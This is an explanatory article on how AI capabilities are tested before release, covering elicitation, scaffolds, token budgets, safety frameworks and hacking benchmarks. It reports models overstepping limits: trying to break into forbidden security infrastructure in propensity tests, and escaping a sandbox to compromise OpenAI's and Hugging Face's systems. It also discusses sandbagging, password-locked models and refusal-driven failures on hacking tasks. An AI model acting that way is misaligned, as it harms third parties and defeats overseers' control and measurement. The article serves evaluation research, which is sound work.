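# Forecasting and stress-testing AI capabilities before release

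## What a capability test before release is meant to show

A capability test is a structured trial of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Developers and outside testers run these trials before a system's public release, and they test most carefully for abilities that could lead to grave harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, states that the aim is to determine whether a model has capabilities that could raise risks to public safety and security. A low score alone does not show that a model is safe to release.

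### Models, agents and scores

A capability test examines a model, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers so that the function continues a text in a useful way. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and on its own it can produce only text. To let it act, engineers add a scaffold, which is software that carries out the commands the model writes, for instance on a command line or in a web browser, and feeds the results back. The scaffold also stores notes and lets the model try again after a mistake. A model that works through many steps by itself in this way is called an agent.

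A test result always applies to a model with a particular scaffold, set of instructions and token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write on one task before the test stops it. With a better scaffold or a larger budget, the same model may do much better. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers measured and the best that anyone could get from the same model.

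A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model completed. Tests of hacking ability often use capture-the-flag tasks. The tester hides a piece of data, the flag, in a practice system with a weakness, and the model passes if it returns the flag, which it should be able to reach only by exploiting that weakness. Marking is automatic, so testers can easily run hundreds of these tasks, but each one is short and has a solution that someone built in. A cyber range, which is a simulated network of many machines, is closer to a real attack. The agent has to find its own way from a first foothold to a distant goal, and testers can record how far it got.

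Even a perfect score needs interpreting. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can write exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) for known flaws. Astra's training data may well have included solutions to these flaws, a problem known as contamination, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

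### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when it is well equipped and trying. Propensity is how often it does something in given circumstances when it is able to. A model can be more capable of attacks but less prone to unauthorized ones. Astra is a much stronger attacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results reversed when OpenAI tested propensity using the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, another exploit-writing test. OpenAI made it possible for the agent to try to break into the surrounding security infrastructure, which was forbidden, instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

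A single demonstration can show that a model is able to do something, but measuring how often it does so takes many trials in circumstances like the ones that matter. OpenAI obtained both figures in a simulated environment where its safeguards did not intervene, so they are not rates for ordinary use. A result of zero could also mean that the model recognised the trap and avoided it for that reason.

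A model's propensities affect its score on a capability test, whether or not testers intend this. A model that refuses a dangerous task, or deliberately does it badly, gets a low score even if it could do the task well.

### Who tests, and when

Developers do much of the testing themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most keep the team that assesses a model separate from the team that builds it. They also hire contractors such as Irregular, a security company that builds cyber exercises and tests models on them.

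The UK and US governments each have their own testing body. The UK AI Security Institute is the larger of the two. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, put its funding at almost six times that of its American counterpart and its staff at more than three times. The article also noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for their newest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The American centre, long known as CAISI and now as CAISSI, is part of the US Department of Commerce. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press'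 *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

Private organisations do a growing share of this work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a November 2026 arrangement under which METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and three other outside groups work with OpenAI's internal models, training data and monitoring systems. Much of that work concerns whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards would catch them if they did not, rather than what the models can do. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

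The timing of a test depends on the danger. An amateur generally can't get a model's help with a weapon until the model is released, so a test for that risk can wait until shortly before release. But an agent able to attack computers by itself could do damage inside the company while still in training, and thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release. Developers therefore also test during training and before their own staff start to use a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The time available is short. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons take days, and that a closer look at a model near a level of concern takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if testers find something they need to investigate.

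How a company responds to a test result depends on its safety framework, a published policy that ties capability thresholds to safeguards. A threshold is a level of ability that would pose an intolerable risk if the company took no precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. The company does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and for a model that reaches Critical it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy likewise paired capability levels with required protections, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026. OpenAI is rewriting its own, according to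 eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

The Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways to show that a model falls short of a threshold. The one that takes the fewest resources is to compare the model with an older one that the developer judged safe to release. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks, it is presumably safe as well. This does not work if the new model is stronger than its predecessors, but testers can then ask experts which missing skill usually stops an amateur from building a weapon, perhaps practical laboratory work, and check whether the model can supply it. The method that takes the most resources is to simulate the threat from end to end.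 For example, testers can give novices a harmless stand-in for the real task, some with the model and some without, and compare how many succeed.

All of these reach the verdict "safe" because the model, or the people using it, failed to do something, and such failures are weak evidence. When Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a browser's protective isolation and ran commands on the computer underneath, it showed that it could do so. The tester has to check that the model did not remember the answer or fool the grading program, but after that, later failures don't change that result. If Astra had failed, it might have lacked the ability, the right tool or enough tokens, or it might have refused. The Frontier Model Forum advises caution with negative results because they may reflect the design of the experiment, and adds that a model that fails with today's tools may pass the same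 test with tools that come out later.

A measured score is a lower bound on what a model can do. Releasing the model as harmless requires an upper bound, and no single test run supplies one.

OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 depended on this distinction. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems with no human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Although it had not shown that Astra had done so, it tightened security around the model and paused internal work with it that did not yet meet the stricter rules. By 1 September it had demonstrated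 the capability and declared the threshold met. Two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model with stronger protections. Crossing a threshold therefore does not forbid release, but it changes what the developer has to argue. OpenAI could no longer claim that the model lacked the capability, so it had to rely on the claim that its safeguards would hold.

### The argument from a low score to release

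Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as comprehensive, structured arguments about risk that rest on evidence. OpenAI treats them as a goal and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI. The form is still useful because it makes explicit the four premises a developer has to accept to justify a release based on a low score.

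1. The test drew out nearly all that the model can do.
2. The model was not holding back or acting for the test.
3. The test covered the situations and the volume of use that release will bring.
4. The model's capability will not pass the threshold before the next test.

Therefore the model is safe to release as regards that capability.

The first premise is a claim about the testers' skill and resources. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the elements that company policies share, an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate a model's full capabilities. But a team with two weeks and one scaffold may still miss capabilities that the many people working on the model after release will find.

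A model's own behavior can also distort the test result. The model may deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging, or behave differently because it believes it is being tested. A test can become less reliable over time even if it doesn't change, because, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns, an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

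Premise 3 is about coverage. OpenAI concedes that nobody can test a model in every possible environment, so all tests are stand-ins, and that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use, let alone in a test. Tests can also miss rare capabilities. If a model succeeds at something once in many thousands of attempts, a few hundred trials will probably not show it, and the public will make far more attempts. Users also do things that testers leave out. For example, the Frontier Model Forum describes an attacker who combines a model that is good at generating ideas with another that is good at carrying them out, after testers have examined each separately and found neither capable enough on its own.

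The fourth premise is a forecast, because a finished model can still become more capable. People keep writing better scaffolds and finding better ways to instruct it, and the developer may train it further. A test result therefore stays valid for a limited time, and the developer has to guess how long when setting the date of the next test.

A little notation shows how the premises fit together. Let *s* be the measured score, *g* the elicitation gap, *d* the growth in capability before the next test, and *T* the threshold on the same scale. The developer needs

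*s* + *g* + *d* < *T*

and the test supplies only *s*. Since *g* cannot be negative, a score at or above *T* settles the matter against the model at once, whatever the other terms may be. A score below *T* settles nothing until someone has put a limit on *g* and *d*. Premises 1 and 2 say that *g* is small, and premise 4 says that *d* is. Premise 3 says that the tasks behind *s* are a fair sample of what people will do with the model. The notation is tidier than practice, though. Frameworks define their thresholds in words, such as "many hardened real-world critical systems", while benchmarks yield percentages, and somebody has to judge which percentage corresponds to the words.

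Capability testing also assumes that the test itself harms nobody. Testers try to ensure this by running the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which its actions are supposed to have no effect outside. But to see the most that a model can do, testers often switch off the filters that would block dangerous actions in the released product, and NIST says that developers frequently give government evaluators models with reduced or removed safeguards. The tests that come closest to showing a model's full ability therefore depend most on the sandbox. In July 2026 a sandbox failed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal cybersecurity tests the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and then the systems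 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others, though nobody had told them to attack it.

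## How prompts, tools and further training raise a model's measured ability

The first premise of the argument for release is that the test drew out nearly all that the model can do. In the notation above, this means that the elicitation gap *g* is small. To define the gap exactly, take a finished model and let *P*(*e*) be its score with equipment *e*, which covers the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the number of attempts and any light further training. Let *A* be the set of all equipment that someone could plausibly give the model. Then

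*g* = (the highest *P*(*e*) for any *e* in *A*) − *P*(the equipment in the test)

Testers measure the score a model reaches with their own equipment. They never learn the highest possible score, because *A* has no end and somebody may later write a better prompt. An experiment can therefore show that the gap between the two scores is at least, say, ten points, but not that it is at most ten.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the ability itself. For example, a tester may ask the model to translate French like a professional, but may not paste in a French-English dictionary. This definition excludes abilities that only further training would unlock. In its guidelines for testers, METR (2024) includes abilities that a moderate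 amount of further training could unlock, because an employee or someone who stole the model could retrain it.

New training can also give a model an ability it never had, and in the scores this looks the same as elicitation. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce identical scores before fine-tuning (further training on a fairly small set of examples), and that both can improve with more data. The difference lies in how much the model has to absorb from the examples. Their measure, excess description length, is the sum over all training examples of

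(loss on the example before training on it) − (the finished model's average loss on new examples)

where loss is the prediction error, here in bits. Suppose that fine-tuning on 1,000 four-choice questions takes a model from pure guessing, a loss of 2 bits per question, to a loss of 0.2. If the ability was already there and ten examples bring it out, the sum is about 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. If the model had to learn the subject and its loss fell steadily over all 1,000 questions, the sum is about 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 bits. This matters for safety because anyone who can fine-tune the model and has a handful of examples can reach the 18-bit ability.

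If the grading program rejects correct answers, the recorded score is wrong even for the setup the testers chose. Fixing the program corrects a fault in the test and does not close an elicitation gap. Testers need to look for such faults first, or they will spend their time rewriting prompts to get around a bug.

### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

Points on one benchmark don't convert into points on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore expressed the gains from different methods in a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the computing power used for training to get the same improvement without the method.

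Toolformer is a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Training the underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, while training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, or roughly 20 times as many. With its tools, Toolformer outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, so its compute-equivalent gain on those tests was more than about 20. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of the original training. Toolformer gained almost nothing on translation, although one of its tools was a translator, so a compute-equivalent gain applies only to a particular method on a particular task.

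| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each use (multiple of the plain model's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
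| Scaffold that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Best of 100 answers, chosen by a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1 |

Davidson and colleagues took these estimates from other researchers' published results and have little confidence in any single one. The models are also now old.

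Prompting changes only the text the model reads. Worked examples show it what a good answer looks like, and a request to reason step by step lets it write down intermediate results and build on them. Part of this gain is now built into the models, which often reason at length without a special prompt. Testers use a setting called reasoning effort to adjust how much a model reasons. According to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government testing bodies, more effort generally means better performance at a higher cost.

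Tools let a model fetch facts it never learned and run calculations it would get wrong on its own. The scaffold controls when the model plans, acts and checks its work. ReAct, the simplest scaffold in common use, alternates between taking an action and reading the result. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with ReAct and with two scaffolds that make the model plan first. The benchmark consists of general-assistant tasks that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 6. Among the three Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most on these tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The comparison is imperfect because the ReAct agent had a different web tool from the other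 two and Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off.

Better-known scaffolds do not always raise scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant advantage for Claude Code over plain ReAct with the same model, or for OpenAI's Codex over METR's own scaffold with GPT-5. METR's tasks run without a human, whereas people mostly use the two products interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help even though no user was present. On a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench Pro, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the scaffold mainly affected cost. One model, Kimi K3, used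 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found across several benchmarks that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without changing its total score. A tester who wants to know what a model can do should therefore try several scaffolds and look at every task the model solved with any of them.

Repeated attempts help most when someone can recognise a right answer. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. If nobody can tell which answer is right, the tester can train a second model to rate the answers, or submit the most common one. Someone writing an exploit needs neither method, because running the exploit shows whether it works. Larger token budgets also raise scores. *How Inference Compute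 Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its results with larger budgets as a conservative lower bound because it used only one simple scaffold.

### Fine-tuning and password-locked models

Fine-tuning can draw out more ability than the other methods because it changes the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, testers continue training the model on correct demonstrations of the task. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat what a grader scored well. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the computing that the original training did, but someone has to produce the demonstrations or build the grader, and testers need access to the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) or to a service that retrains it.

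It is hard to tell how well any of these methods works on an ordinary model, since nobody knows the model's true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding an ability themselves, training a strong model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. On programming tasks, a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters by default gave poor answers like those of a model about a seventh of its size, but gave good answers with the password. The score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover. They then tried to recover it without the password on programming problems, school-competition mathematics, explanations of errors in code, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They used separate problems for hiding the ability, recovering it and measuring the result.

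On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because the model can learn little from a one-letter answer. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. With demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked model became better than the weaker one but stayed below its own hidden level, however many it was trained on. Reinforcement learning could recover most of the ability from poor demonstrations, as long as they were good enough to start from.

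In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary password-locked models alongside others whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. They built the second kind with circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered what circuit-breaking had hidden. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it, and suggest that combining techniques works better than using one alone.

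A retest from November 2026 complicates that advice. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, applied several methods to Mistral models with both kinds of lock. On the password-locked base model, putting five worked examples in the prompt gave an accuracy of 57.8%, while fine-tuning the whole model on a small number of demonstrations averaged 28.2% and varied widely from run to run. On the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning did better, at 58.4% compared with 26.8% for the worked examples, though writing the beginning of the model's answer for it did slightly better still. The researchers' own method retrains only selected attention heads, the components through which a model relates different parts of a text. It gave steadier results and was the best of the training methods on three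 of the four models. Fine-tuning with too few examples can therefore be worse than a good prompt, and a tester who tries only one method may pick the wrong one.

The researchers built all of these locks themselves, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that they may be easier to remove than whatever makes a model underperform on purpose. There is also a limit to how much human demonstrations can help. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, notes that AI agents on one set of research-engineering tasks ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did, so training such an agent to copy people could make it worse at the task.

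### Ordinary causes of a low score

Most underestimates have more ordinary causes than a locked ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found several by reading its own logs. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 capture-the-flag tasks. In about 30% of its attempts, one model did almost nothing but refuse. It typed variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" into the tool for submitting flags, and called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring program counted these attempts as failures, so AISI could not say whether the model was able to solve the tasks.

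Other models gave up after an initial attempt. They declared the task impossible, asked a nonexistent user for more information, or wrote long farewell messages and stopped using their tools. AISI had also set reasoning to "high" for all models that offered it, but two of them hardly reasoned at all. A success rate does not show any of these behaviours. The two newest models rarely gave up in these ways, though one still refused outright in about a tenth of its attempts.

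METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with ability and a small fix would remove it on almost any task. Examples include refusals, bugs, and an agent submitting its answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. METR's guidelines tell testers to fix spurious failures even during the final test, or to count those runs as successes. Failures with no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, should count as failures if the testers tried in earnest to reduce them beforehand. Some failures fall in between. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on one task, but telling it to hurry would make it do worse on another. METR described these categories as informed guesses that it had not yet tested.

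Weak or broken tools can lower a score more than a careless prompt. In Starace's experiment, a software fault mainly affected the two planning scaffolds. The difference between the best and worst scaffold for Opus on the harder tasks was 14 points when the affected runs were counted as wrong answers, instead of 28. Tasks can also be faulty, because the instructions are ambiguous, a file is missing, or the human who tried the task first had information that the agent lacks. When METR tested Claude Code and Codex, the scoring program at first rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. NAAIMES adds that the model's host may be serving a degraded version, such as one with its numbers rounded to save memory, and advises testers to compare early results with published scores.

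Finding these problems takes time that testers often lack. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of time horizons (the length of task an AI can complete) and did less for the others. Close testing of a model before release may last only a few days. Starace also cites an older experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

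### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

Elicitation depends partly on skill, and results from one team's prompts are hard to compare with another's. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist the institute wrote to make its teams' experiments comparable. The experimenters first measure a baseline score with a plain set-up, so that they can tell what a new prompt or tool adds. They also choose a type of analysis and run a small pilot study.

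Next they divide the tasks. NAAIMES, which refers readers to AISI's protocol on this point, recommends three non-overlapping sets: two to five tasks for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end. For a benchmark of 200 tasks, that might be 4, 150 and 46. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. According to the guide, testing on the tasks used for tuning is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The resulting score may reflect tricks that work only on those tasks.

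Next, the team elicits the model's capabilities by fixing glaring failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying prompting techniques that might help, including step-by-step reasoning. NAAIMES advises recording each change, the reason for it and its effect. The team then runs the final configuration on the untouched tasks. AISI's researchers report both positive and negative results in a shared format so that colleagues do not repeat failed approaches. Apart from the checklist, AISI uses elicitation experiments to judge what a model could do for malicious actors with different levels of elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power.

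### Whether heavy elicitation overstates the danger

Few people will spend weeks building a scaffold for a chatbot, and fewer will fine-tune one, so a score that took that much effort exaggerates what ordinary users will achieve. NAAIMES advises testers who want to measure typical performance to keep close to real conditions. A developer who wants to know how much a model helps an untrained person should test it with untrained people.

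A test for dangerous capabilities has to cover the most capable person who might misuse the model. Redwood Research describes the testers in such a test as substitutes for the feared user. Their result puts an upper limit on the risk only if they are at least as capable as that user. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to use a model, and each is probably more skilled, so a lone terrorist probably can't get anything out of the model that the contractors can't. The same contractors would be a poor substitute for a state intelligence agency with specialists and a large computing budget.

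The contents of the set *A* therefore depend on which user evaluators are worried about. For an amateur with access only to a public chatbot, *A* contains prompts and freely available software, and a score that depends on fine-tuning overstates the risk. For someone who has stolen the weights, *A* also includes fine-tuning, and a test without it is too weak. For an agent attacking computers from inside the company that built it, *A* includes the company's own best scaffolds, so a single elicited score cannot cover all three cases.

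Even a well-chosen team of testers represents the intended user only for a while, because that user can adopt new methods as researchers publish them. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests testing again after release when a model gets new tools, a longer context window or domain-specific fine-tuning, or when new elicitation methods appear. Davidson and colleagues also propose a buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of ability considered dangerous. If a retest gives a worse result, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model as long as it stays on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public, a retest can still reveal a danger, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

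## How a limit on computing during the test hides ability

If the token budget for a test is too small, tasks that the model could have finished count as failures.

At each step of a task, an agent reads the record of its work so far, including the instructions, its earlier reasoning and the output of every command. It then writes more reasoning and the next command. AISI's tests count all of this text towards the budget, so each step uses more tokens as the record grows. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the first step uses about 1,000 tokens and the hundredth about 100,000. All 100 steps together use 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens. A budget of 2.5 million would run out after about 70 steps.

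The record can't grow past what a model can read at once, which in some cases is 200,000 tokens. Testers get around this limit with compaction, in which the model writes a summary to replace the older part of the record. This lets the agent keep working, but the summary may leave out a detail the agent needs later.

A tester with 10 million tokens per task can use them for one long attempt or ten separate attempts of 1 million each. In a long attempt, the agent can build on what it has found and correct its mistakes, whereas with separate attempts a bad early guess ruins only one of them. But if even the quickest solution takes 3 million tokens, all ten short attempts will fail.

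### The capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's score against its token budget. Testers don't need new runs for every point on the curve. They can run each attempt once with a large budget and note how many tokens the agent had used when it first solved the task. The score at a budget of *t* tokens is then

*C*(*t*) = (attempts that had solved their task by *t* tokens) / (all attempts)

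An attempt still unfinished at *t* counts as a failure at that point. This scoring assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller token budget, which may not hold if it can see how many tokens it has left. METR checks its curves for a sudden rise at the end, which could mean that agents running short of tokens rushed to submit their answers.

Take an invented benchmark of three tasks, which a model can solve with 1, 8 and 40 million tokens.

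| Budget per task | 1-million task | 8-million task | 40-million task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | solved | failed | failed | 33% |
| 10 million | solved | solved | failed | 67% |
| 50 million | solved | solved | solved | 100% |

An agent's score can't fall as its computing budget grows, because a task it has solved stays solved. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on the agent's ability, since a larger budget would have given a higher score.

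A score that stops rising as the budget grows may rise again at a larger budget. In the example, a tester who doubled the budget from 10 to 20 million tokens would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit. A small budget can also hide the difference between two models. An older model might solve only the first task, however many tokens it gets. At 2.5 million tokens the two models would have the same score, but at 50 million the newer one would score 100% and the older one 33%.

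### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

In June 2026 Jessica McFadyen and colleagues at AISI published capability curves for 12 models and seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Their main experiment used three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model attempted every task in five benchmarks ten times. For the other two benchmarks, both on hacking, the researchers reused results that AISI had collected in a similar way from an overlapping set of models.

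All the agents had large budgets and used compaction. In the main experiment, an agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but the attempt ended early if a second model judged that the agent kept submitting the same answer. In half of the attempts, the agent learned after each submission whether the answer was right or how many marks it had earned, while in the other half it received only an acknowledgement.

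The table compares the largest budget in common use with the budget used in the experiment. The gain is the average across models, in percentage points. The researchers treated a curve as having levelled off if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain | Where the curves levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | Still rising for all six models |
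| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Varied by model |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Early for the two oldest models, later or not at all for most others |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Mostly between the typical and tested budgets |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Within the typical budget for all six |
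| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | – | 50 million | – | Still rising for all ten models |
| The Last Ones (AISI's cyber range) | – | 100 million | – | Still rising for three of five models |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points is less than two tasks, and the newer models may have seen some of the problems in training. The small gain on TerminalBench depends on the starting point. That benchmark limits working time instead of tokens. Its limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes, and the 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. Readers often can't make such comparisons from published scores, because 42 of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues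 checked for these seven benchmarks did not state a token limit.

Allowing more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks in the main experiment, with gains ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-bench Pro, further answers added 16 points with feedback and 13 without it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether an agent eventually succeeded.

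Agents usually stopped producing new answers before they used up their token budget. Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the agent kept repeating an answer. On TerminalBench, about a third of attempts used the whole budget. A flat curve may therefore come from a simple scaffold that lets the agent repeat itself, and a scaffold that pushed it to try new approaches might do better.

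The researchers also compared one attempt at the full budget with ten attempts at a tenth of the budget each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where any result above the median counted as a solution. It added only 3 points each on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench. On those three benchmarks, one long attempt did better until the total budget was close to its maximum. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts even at the full budget. A tester who gives the newest models many short attempts may therefore miss what they can do in a single long one.

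### AISI's cyber tasks and The Last Ones

AISI had already seen larger budgets improve results in its own cyber tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a study with the security company Irregular, in which AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. Extra budget had rarely helped earlier models, which lost track of their work, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long stretches. But models released from November 2025 onwards made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

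Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, including stealing credentials, moving between machines and copying data out of a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It found that no model could finish with a budget under 30 million tokens.

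Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model, and its average was still rising at that limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. These results apply to small, weakly defended networks, because The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

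The later version's curve did level off, with most of the steps complete. The curve of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, leveled off much lower. Even a clear stall doesn't show what the model lacks. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that such a model may lack the hacking skill for one step or be unable to keep a long plan going.

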